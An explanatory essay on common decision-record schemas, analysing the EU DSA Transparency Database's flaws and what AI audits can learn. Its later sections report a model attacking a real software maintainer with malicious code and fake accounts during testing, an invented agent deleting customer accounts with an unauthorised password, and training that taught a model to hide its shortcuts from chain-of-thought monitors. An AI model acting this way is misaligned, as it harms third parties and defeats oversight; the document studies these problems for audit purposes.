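Regulators of company accounts let companies add their own codes. For content moderation, the EU instead gave all online platforms, including social networks, shops and app stores, the same fields and lists of values. Several lists include "other" for anything that does not fit. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post, hides a product or suspends an account must send the affected user a statement of reasons. It must also file a version without personal data in the DSA Transparency Database, which anyone can download.

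The database opened on 25 September 2023 for platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Other platforms joined from February 2024. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, counted almost 1.5 billion statements from 16 platforms in the first 100 days. Google Shopping filed 68% of them, while the online fashion shop Zalando filed nine statements in total.

A single schema for decisions about both loans and chest scans would be harder to apply than the EU's schema for moderation decisions. Platforms differ a great deal, but their moderation decisions all restrict something a user put online and all fall under one law.

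### Two valid statements about one removal

In an invented case, a video site's software finds a video advertising diet pills and removes it before any person looks at it. The table shows two statements the site could file, using the fields in the European Commission's *API and Schema*.

| Field | What the schema accepts | Detailed statement | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Limits on visibility, payments, the service or the account | Content removed | Content removed |
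| Ground | Illegal, or against the platform's terms | Against the terms | Against the terms |
| Why the content breaks the terms | Free text | "Sells prescription diet pills" | "Breaks our rules" |
| Category | One of 16 | Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products | Other violation of provider's terms and conditions |
| Keywords | Optional, from a list | Prohibited or restricted products | Blank |
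| Content type | One or more of eight | Video | Other: "post" |
| Facts relied on | Free text | "Software recognised the packaging of a banned product" | "Policy violation" |
| Automated detection | Yes or no | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully, partially or not | Fully | Partially |

The schema also requires dates, the countries where the restriction applies, and whether the platform acted on a complaint or on its own initiative. Both statements would be valid under the published rules. The vague one would fit almost any removal, so it fails the formal test of whether a reader can tell from the record what was wrong with the video.

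Real statements often look like the vague one. This may be because the list has no fitting value, the platform has no incentive to be specific, or platforms interpret the same field differently. Each cause needs a different remedy.

### Decisions that no value fits

Trujillo and colleagues analysed all 353.12 million statements that eight social networks filed in the first 100 days. More than half of those from Facebook and Instagram gave the content type as "other", with a label showing that the target was an account. The schema had a field for suspending an account, but its list of content types did not include accounts, so Meta, which owns both networks, had little choice but to use "other".

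The missing value also makes the dates hard to interpret. The "content date" is the day someone posted the content or, if the target is an account, the day its owner registered. Facebook acted more than 30 days after this date in 21.5% of its statements. It may have been slow to remove old posts, or quick to suspend accounts that had existed for years. Groesch and colleagues (2025) also criticised the lack of a clear way to record actions against accounts (discussed in Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*).

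A required field can cause a similar problem when the platform does not know the answer. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, found a statement in which the team explained that it did not know when the content had appeared. The platform had entered the date of its decision in the required date field so that it could submit the statement. Unlike FHIR, the EU's schema has no way to mark a date as unknown.

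### Detail that platforms had no incentive to give

Pinterest and LinkedIn gave the content type as "other" in every statement. The list of content types doesn't easily explain Pinterest's choice, since it has values for images and videos and lets a platform choose several at once. In late 2025 Pinterest was still choosing "other" every time, and 99.7% of its labels read "Pin", its own name for a post. The list explains LinkedIn's choice slightly better, because LinkedIn mostly moderated advertisements and the list has no value for those, but an advertisement is still text, an image or a video.

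About 83% of YouTube's early statements had a keyword, and it was always "other", although the list had 55 values. YouTube said it had not finished mapping its own categories onto the list. This was a reasonable excuse at first, because the Commission had consulted platforms on a draft schema only in mid-2023.

None of the eight networks filled in the optional field for the content's language. Trujillo and colleagues point out that most of them probably know the language already, since they use it to sell targeted advertising, and presume that the networks left the field blank because they were allowed to.

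*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) compared the database's first 100 days with the 100 days to 31 October 2024. On average, platforms put 42.68% of their statements in the category "scope of platform service" in the first period and 41.04% in the second. This category covered such different things as age limits, language requirements, banned goods and nudity. Lack of time cannot explain why platforms still used it so heavily a year later.

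The average does not show how much individual platforms changed. YouTube and Snapchat used the category much less in the second period, while Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more. The Commission did not revise the list until 2025, so a lack of suitable values is unlikely to explain these changes. Unless YouTube and Snapchat had started to remove very different content, they could have been more specific from the beginning.

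A platform gains little by being specific. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) argues that the reporting tools let platforms meet the formal requirements with minimal or vague detail. A detailed statement also gives critics more to dispute. Seven of the eight networks based nearly all their early decisions on their own terms rather than the law, perhaps because a company can interpret its own rules more freely.

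The same habits appear beyond social media. Kaushal and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million statements from all the large platforms in the database, including shops and app stores. Trujillo and colleagues (2026) list this study and Papaevangelou and Votta (2024) among several that found platforms often chose broad categories and mostly cited their terms without naming the exact rule. Kaushal and colleagues concluded that the database gives some insight into moderation, but that its reliance on self-reporting limits transparency and legal certainty.

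Making more fields compulsory would help, and Trujillo and colleagues recommend doing so for keywords. But a platform that must choose a keyword can still choose "other", as YouTube's statements show.

### Fields that platforms read differently

Meta stated in its transparency report that software had automatically removed 46.68 million pieces of content from Facebook in about five months of 2023, or 94% of all removals there. But in the database, Facebook and Instagram recorded none of their decisions as fully automated and most as partially automated.

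The Commission's guidance says that in a fully automated decision "the entire decision-process was carried out without human intervention", but it does not define the decision process. Meta employs people to check its software's accuracy, and it may have counted their work as part of the process. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that reading, arguing that a decision is fully automated if nobody was directly involved in detecting or judging the particular post or account. A bank whose staff test its scoring model once a month would have the same difficulty deciding how to fill in a field for human involvement.

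A few hundred of Snapchat's statements credited reports to "trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities appoint to report illegal content. At the time, no authority had appointed any. Snapchat runs its own programme with the same name and was probably referring to that.

Categories can overlap too. In the original schema, a platform could record a removed nude image under "pornography or sexualized content" or under "scope of platform service", which had its own keyword for nudity. The documentation encouraged platforms to give several categories, but they almost never did. If one platform reported more pornography than another, a reader could not tell whether it had removed more or classified it differently.

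Here a new value or a compulsory field would do little good. Platforms need definitions, preferably with examples of borderline cases.

### X's implausible statements

X's statements are harder to explain. In the first 100 days, X gave the content type as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, in 99.8% of them. In every statement, it reported that it had used no automation and had acted on the day the content appeared. But Papaevangelou and Votta found that other platforms acted quickly when they relied heavily on automation.

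X filed only 466,400 statements in 100 days, but its own transparency report, which covered an overlapping period of 54 days, listed about 2 million actions against accounts. Nearly all of these actions were for manipulation and spam, and X attributed 74.3% of them to automated systems.

None of the three causes explains this well. The schema has values for text and for account suspensions, and no reasonable definition of "not automated" includes software that suspends accounts by itself. A platform that wanted to be vague could have chosen "other". The statements were probably incomplete or wrong, and a schema can't prevent that. When Brandes rewrote an invented decision record to hide a disagreement between the people who made the decision, the false version passed every automatic check.

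Simple checks could catch some errors, however. Shahi and colleagues found more than 12,000 TikTok statements from one day in May 2024 in which TikTok had apparently moderated content before anyone posted it. The Commission's published rules require a restriction to end no earlier than it begins, but they don't require content to exist before a platform restricts it.

### Surges around the 2024 European elections

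Europeans elected a new Parliament on 6–9 June 2024, and the Parliament elected the Commission's president on 18 July. Shahi and colleagues examined 1.58 billion statements from the same eight networks, covering March to October, to see whether the networks moderated differently around the two votes. They found no clear change in how much or how quickly the networks acted.

They then looked at five unusual surges. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, extended the work to eight:

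| Surge in 2024 | What the statements showed | Connected with the elections? |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, 8 May | Improper job offers | Unclear |
| TikTok, 10 May | Suspended accounts, with generic reasons | Unclear |
| X, 27 June | Synthetic media, as on other days | No sign of it |
| YouTube, 21 July | Advertisements for "other restricted businesses" | Unclear |
| Pinterest, 21 August | Slightly more graphic violence than usual | Probably not |
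| LinkedIn, 11 September | Comments with election misinformation | Probably |
| Facebook, 29 September | Accounts that broke a broad section of Meta's terms | Unclear |
| YouTube, 30 September | Fraudulent advertisements | No sign of it |

It was unclear whether three of the original five surges, and four of the eight, were related to the elections. For example, YouTube's restricted businesses include sellers of government documents and official services, which might have been related to voting, but the statements did not give the type of business.

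LinkedIn's September surge was different because the company had used the category "negative effects on civic discourse or elections". The researchers learned more from this specific value than from millions of generic ones, but some doubt remained because the category doesn't specify which election. They date the comments to mid-July, between the two votes, although the delay of about 45 days that they report would put the comments in late July, after both votes.

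The lack of an overall change is also hard to interpret. Platforms claimed in their risk assessments that they had taken special measures for the elections, such as setting up dedicated teams. They may have done less than they claimed, or the categories may have been too broad to show a difference. Some measures would not appear in the database at all, because a platform files a statement only when it restricts something.

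### What the free text adds

Free text could make up for vague categories by letting a platform explain exactly what was wrong. Brandes tested this with one statement from each of 25 platforms, including Airbnb, Reddit, the Chrome Web Store and several national marketplaces. A language model coded the statements, and he checked the coding.

Of the 25 statements, 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, even though the schema has a field for that. Under a stricter reading, only one statement gave a full explanation. It concerned a browser extension that asked for two named permissions it did not use. Others restated the category or described the moderation process. One had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for facts. Another listed five possible reasons. Its keyword suggested that the problem was content not written in German, but the statement gave the language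 as German.

The sample is small, and 23 of the statements come from a single day, so these proportions may not hold for the whole database. But the examples do show that platforms can fill in a required text field without giving a reason.

Brandes also compared the schema itself with ten questions that he thinks any decision record should answer. It can answer four in full, such as who decided and which restriction followed, and two in part. It has no field for the other four:

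- why the matter was uncertain
- what must stay true for the restriction to hold
- whether someone else could work out the decision again
- how to challenge it.

The last gap is less serious than it looks, because the law requires platforms to include this information in the statement they send to the user. A user contesting a removal needs that statement rather than the public database, which researchers can use to count removals.

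### The revision of July 2025

On 1 July 2025, the Commission revised the schema and introduced common templates for platforms' transparency reports, which had previously come in many formats. The templates and the database now use much of the same terminology. Statements from before that date remain in the old schema, and the Commission publishes a table that links old values to new ones.

The revision added categories such as "consumer information infringements" and "cyber violence", along with more precise keywords. It also renamed "scope of platform service" to "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The new name describes a residual category more accurately, but the category's contents have probably changed too. The revision dropped "pornography or sexualized content", which had been the most common category for Pinterest and X, so a platform that removes legal pornography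 because its terms forbid it may now have to use the residual category.

Cimino saw a problem with residual codes such as "other", because their meaning depends on the rest of the list. If the use of "other" rises after July 2025, platforms may be classifying their decisions more vaguely, or they may only have lost a category. The keywords "adult sexual material" and "nudity" would show which happened, but they are optional.

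The new schema dropped some distinctions. The old one had separate keywords for misinformation, disinformation and foreign manipulation of information, and the new one has a single keyword for all three. Someone studying an election can no longer use keywords to tell a false rumour from a foreign government's campaign.

The revision did not fix several of the oldest problems. The list of content types still has no value for an account, keywords and language are still optional, and platforms still disagree about what counts as a fully automated decision. The Commission's documentation of the field for automated decisions is also inconsistent. It lists three permitted values, but its example error message lists only "Yes" and "No".

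### The statements compared with the first common reports

The first reports in the new format came out in early 2026 and covered the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci compared them with the 630.27 million statements that the eight networks had filed for the same period. The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative under its terms, and its two columns should match.

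| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
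| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |

The figures in Facebook's, Instagram's and Pinterest's own reports are fairly close to those in the database. YouTube's figures for advertisements almost agree, but its report lists about 176 times as many actions on users' content as the database does.

Snapchat's figures for users' notices of illegal content differ in the opposite direction, with about 1.76 million statements in the database but only 2,961 actions in its report. Snapchat may have counted ordinary complaints as legal notices in the database but not in the report. That would not explain why it filed only 2.45 million statements of any kind but reported 19.79 million actions.

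Different readings may explain some of the discrepancy. Trujillo and colleagues also suspect that companies prepare the two sets of figures through partly separate processes. X is the clearest example. On the researchers' own scale from 1 to 5, its statements scored 1.00 and its report scored 4.67, tied for the highest. A missing option is an unlikely cause, since both formats distinguish decisions made on a platform's own initiative from those prompted by a notice. Deliberate vagueness is also a poor explanation, because the platforms published the higher figures themselves.

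The platforms' reports still did not match their statements on automation. Facebook and Instagram again described extensive automated moderation in their reports but filed no statements recording a fully automated decision. YouTube's report and statements had nearly the same counts for advertisements, but the report showed a much higher share of automated decisions.

The new templates also had fields that some platforms could not fill in. They required the accuracy of automated moderation in each official EU language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country. Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of content. After two years with a fixed schema, Trujillo and colleagues recommend allowing extensions under clear conditions for such cases, which would bring the schema closer to a common core with controlled additions. They also recommend defining terms more precisely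 and checking files automatically before publication.

### Whether the common schema deserves credit for exposing the problems

Supporters of a common schema can argue that people know about these failures by several platforms only because the schema exists. If X had described its decisions in its own format, it would have been hard to see how unusual its claims about automation were. Trujillo and colleagues had to extract figures from the 2023 reports by hand, but the new templates let them compare the reports with the database using a program.

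This is a good argument for sharing counts, dates and fields about automation, where most of the contradictions appeared. It is much less convincing for the reasons given for decisions. A statement that puts a removal under "other violation" contradicts almost nothing, so no comparison will expose it. Many of the discoveries also needed a second source. A reader with only the database would have seen Facebook's decisions recorded as partially automated and had little reason to doubt it.

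Platforms did not always correct problems after they were exposed. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly because of X's lack of transparency. In the second half of 2025, X was still reporting that almost all the content it restricted was synthetic media and that it had used practically no automation.

Outsiders cannot correct the statements, because the database does not contain the moderated content. The DSA gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms, but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes that this access has not proved reliable. The paper instead uses language models to link the database's categories to platforms' published terms. These links can help a reader find the rule a platform probably applied, but they do not show whether the post broke it.

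## What an AI audit can conclude from a common record

Researchers found many of the contradictions in platforms' moderation statements by comparing the statements with the platforms' other reports. An auditor who has only coded records cannot make that comparison. A common record is most useful for tracing and counting decisions, less useful for comparing systems, and least useful for explaining why a system did something.

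### Tracing one decision

To trace a decision, an auditor needs its ID, the time of each step, the system and its version, the inputs, the output, and links to related decisions. They also need to know who or what acted at each step, and with whose permission. These fields can work in both a bank and a hospital, as long as the schema defines which event each timestamp refers to.

The field that records who acted can be misleading when an AI agent works on someone's behalf. In the invented example of the 4,000 deleted customer accounts, the agent used a password from an unrelated file. If the password was the administrator's, the deletion would be logged under the administrator's name, though the administrator had no part in it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a similar problem in software that checks permissions.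 A person may delegate a task to one agent, which passes it to another, which calls a tool, but the software typically records only the most recent caller. Tallam proposes recording the whole chain, with narrower permissions at each step, so that an auditor can check whether the person who delegated the task had the authority that the agent used.

Auditors can also read too much into a digital signature. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype that signs a receipt each time a program applies a company's policy to an AI request. The signature shows that someone with the right key signed the record, but not that the model ran as stated. The prototype also does not check the model names, user names or times that other software supplies. If the hospital's software entered the wrong time for the scan's ranking, the record would still have a valid signature.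 An operator could also leave out some requests before sealing a batch of records.

A system that acts before it saves the record can lose the evidence in a crash. Beshane's prototype handled about 27,000 requests per second without waiting for storage, but only about 240 when it waited for each record to reach the disk, and its receipts show whether it waited.

For a serious incident, the auditor should also look for a record kept by someone other than the operator. The company that hosts the customer database may have its own log of the deletion. Under Beshane's design, a customer who has kept a receipt can demand that the operator produce the matching record.

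### Counting decisions

An auditor can count decisions if the records have a type, an outcome and a date, and if everyone agrees on what counts as one decision. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of AI models that had internet access when some of the models acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

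Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts ten of 122 runs across several models, or 8%. The institute's technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action. All three figures can be correct, so a regulator that asked for the "number of incidents" on a form could receive 1, 9, 10 or 19 for the same events.

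A count also covers only the records that someone searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a model reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This result is much more reassuring than the first, although the model would not have reviewed a transcript that lacked the expected signs.

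An auditor of the bank or the hospital should therefore check the total against another source. The number of refusal records should match the number of refusal letters, and the number of rankings should match the number of scans. Gaps in the sequence numbers can reveal deleted records, but not decisions that never received a number.

### Comparing two override rates

Suppose a lender and a hospital use the same schema, with the same yes-or-no field for overrides. Their records show that people overrode 4% of the AI's decisions at the lender and 30% at the hospital. A regulator might conclude that the hospital's AI is much less accurate, or that the lender's staff accept whatever their model outputs.

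At the lender, the value is "yes" only if a loan officer formally reverses the outcome, for example by approving a loan that the model refused. The hospital's program drafts a priority and a short note for each scan. There, the value is "yes" if staff change anything in the draft, including a spelling mistake. The full records might show the following:

| | Lender | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by the AI | 10,000 | 10,000 |
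| Decisions that a person reviewed | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Outcome reversed | 400 | 350 |
| Outcome kept, but something else changed | 2,200 | 2,650 |

If both count only reversals, the rates are 4% at the lender and 3.5% at the hospital. If both count any change, they are 26% and 30%. Most of the original gap therefore came from the different definitions. Among reviewed decisions, the reversal rate is 10% at the lender and 3.5% at the hospital, so the lender now has the higher rate.

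The regulator could not have worked this out from the coded records. The lender's 4% shows only that people changed something in at least 4% of decisions, and possibly in all of them. The hospital's 30% means that people reversed anywhere from zero to 30% of decisions, so either organisation could have the higher rate on either measure.

To make the rates comparable, each organisation would have to report:

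- which changes it counts, with a separate field for reversals of the outcome
- what it counts as one decision
- how many decisions a person reviewed, and how it selected them
- whether the review took place before the decision had any effect
- how much work an override takes, such as one click or a form that a manager has to sign
- how often later evidence supported the person, and how often the AI.

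A low override rate could mean that the model is accurate or that staff have only 30 seconds to review each case. A high rate is also ambiguous, because staff can override a decision with as little thought as they approve one. An auditor could test the reviewers directly by planting decisions with known errors in their queue and counting how many they catch, with a safeguard to keep the planted errors from affecting real patients or applicants.

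### Comparing AI models on the same cases

Comparisons are more reliable when the auditor controls the cases. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues gave eight models the same 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how far each model went towards attacking someone outside the challenge (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 in 8%.

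OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but apparently for different reasons. Judging by what the models wrote, GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, such as trouble creating an account, and Opus 5.5 mostly because an attack would be harmful or outside its task. A record with only "attack attempted: no" would make the two look equally safe, although GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles were gone.

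Newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from this suspicion. A shared schema would not remove that doubt, since the models may behave differently outside a test.

### Explaining a decision

The refused car loan is fairly easy to explain if the bank has kept the model, the inputs and the pass mark. Suppose the score is a sum of points. The applicant got 10 points for the car and 12 for the time with a bank account, while people at or just above the pass mark averaged 25 and 30. An auditor can change these values and recalculate the score:

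| Change | New score | Result with a pass mark of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | Refused |
| Car raised to 25 points | 595 | Refused |
| Account raised to 30 points | 598 | Refused |
| Both raised | 613 | Approved |

Raising either factor to that average would not have been enough, which a field for one main reason cannot express.

The auditor can explain the score by recalculating it, but this doesn't show whether the decision was appropriate. Solozobov separates these two tasks and notes that many logs contain enough data to replay a decision but too little to judge it. The auditor can get 580 again from the same inputs without learning whether the pass mark suits car loans or whether the bank had the right opening date for the account.

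A software agent has no list of points, and the closest thing to a reason in its record is often its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task. A schema could have a "reason" field for a summary of this text, but even if the summary is faithful, the text itself can be a poor guide to what produced the action.

### How training can distort written reasoning

Developers train models partly by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. If a penalty for bad behaviour also depends on the model's written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the behaviour there.

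Google found evidence of this while preparing the release introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). It analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for shortcuts had reached the model's reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without really doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety document. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

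This could mislead an auditor. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in the first week and 1,260 in the last. An auditor who counted only the shortcuts that the model admitted would find 888 in the first week and about 801 in the last, and would report a 10% fall even though shortcuts had risen by 26%.

In a comparable run, the part of the system that gave the penalty had no access to the model's reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to stop mentioning them in the other run. This was one small run, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

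Other developers have had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that misleading reasoning may make deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake. The problem may also get worse without such accidents. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports OpenAI's finding that some changes to models help them reason without writing anything down, while others give them more control over what they write. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were already weakening.

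A "reason" field could become less informative while its format stays the same. An auditor who relies on it needs to know which model version wrote the text and whether training put any pressure on the reasoning. A bank or hospital that buys the model usually cannot answer questions about its training, so the auditor would have to ask the developer.

### Replaying an agent's decision with changed information

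A better way to explain an agent's action is to rerun the situation with one thing changed. During the July incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and wrote that they were simulated. If this belief caused the attack, evidence that the people were real should have stopped it.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the institute's work on this question, and Järviniemi and colleagues describe the method:

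1. They went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They had a summary made of its work so far, as agent software routinely does in long tasks.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.
3. They let the model continue from the new summary for up to 50 turns, with a program that imitated the internet.
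4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the task.

With about four additions, the model began answering more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

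Recording the model's own reason, "target is simulated", would have pointed to the wrong remedy. A company might have responded by telling its agents more clearly which people were real, but doing so made no difference in these runs. An explicit ban made a large difference, though it did not always work.

The replays do not fully explain why the model attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think it reasoned towards conclusions that let it finish its task. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. But they had little information about the model's training, and a model may act differently if it detects that a replay is simulated, which is why they left GPT-6 Astra's replays out of the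 results.

They also relied heavily on the written reasoning and considered it crucial to understanding the incident. So it is worth keeping, mainly as a source of explanations to test.

The same approach would work for the other invented cases. An auditor could rerun the hospital's program with the doctor's priority set to "urgent" to see whether the blank field affected the ranking. For the deleted accounts, an investigator could replay the session in a copy of the system with a clear label on the real customers, and then again with a rule against using passwords that nobody provided. Both tests need the full record and the same version of the software, which a hospital may have replaced by the time someone asks for it.

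### What a schema encourages people to do

Organisations that know which fields a regulator reads have a reason to make those fields look good. Solozobov distinguishes evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that the process was adequate. A hospital might record a reviewer, a time and "no override" for every scan, but these fields would be just as complete even if the reviewer had clicked through 200 scans in ten minutes.

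A target can make this worse. If a regulator treated override rates below 10% as a sign of careless review, the lender could raise its reported rate from 4% to 26% by counting every change, without its loan officers reviewing any more applications.

Harms that are missing from a list may also go uncounted. Suppose a schema's only values for harm are "financial loss", "physical injury", "discrimination" and "none". The 4,000 customers whose records the agent deleted lost their account histories but perhaps no provable amount of money, so an employee might well choose "none". If other companies did the same, the regulator's yearly table would show no harm from such deletions. Companies would have little reason to measure the harm, and the regulator would have no figures to justify adding a value for it. Complaints are a useful check because the people affected do not have to describe their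 problem in the schema's terms.

### Checking the quality of the records

An auditor can test coded records by comparing a random sample with the full records behind them. If 1% of the hospital's override fields were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, so a clean sample of that size is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. It provides little evidence about rare events such as missed blood clots, so the auditor should also read the full record of every scan whose ranking a later diagnosis contradicted. The auditor should choose the sample after the hospital has submitted its records, because otherwise staff could edit the ones they expect the auditor to read.

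Auditors can use the share of "other" to decide where to look first. If it rises from 5% to 12% of the lender's refusals in a month, there may be a common new reason without a code, or staff may be in a hurry. A sudden fall is also worth checking, since a manager may simply have told staff to stop using the value. Solozobov recommends watching for similar shifts in override rates and decision times. These checks work even if nobody knows yet which decisions were right, but they show only that something changed.

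For fields that need judgement, two people can independently code the same sample of full records. In the override comparison, the same two people should code the lender's and the hospital's records using both definitions. They would then learn how far apart the rates are and whether people can apply the definitions consistently.

Each record should also store the version of the definitions that applied. Suppose the hospital switches in July from counting any change as an override to counting only reversals. Its override rate drops from 30% to 3.5%, although its staff are doing what they did in June. An analyst can see from the version number that the definition changed. If the hospital also uses both definitions for a month, the analyst can estimate how much of the drop comes from the new definition and how much from a real change.

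These checks take staff time, and all of them need full records except those on the share of "other" and the version number. For systems whose decisions can seriously hurt people, a regulator would probably learn more from a small, well-checked sample than from ten more compulsory fields.

### Access beyond the submitted records

None of these checks will find records that an organisation never made or never handed over. To find those gaps, an auditor needs access to the organisation's own systems. Even preparing for outside access can help find missing records. While assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed.

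After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group worked with redacted versions. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. This access is much wider than a common record would provide, but it covers only one incident.

An assessor with continuing access to a company's systems could follow a question from one system to the next. This is valuable when nobody yet knows which record holds the answer, such as whether a penalty reached a model's reasoning. If the company can redact the assessor's reports, outsiders have to trust the assessor about anything the company removes.

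Few organisations that use AI could support a resident assessor, and the small company whose agent deleted its customers' records could not. Its insurer could instead require it to keep full session logs for a fixed period and to open them after an incident. But the insurer would still need the agent's developer to explain how the model was trained, and the company may have no contractual right to ask.
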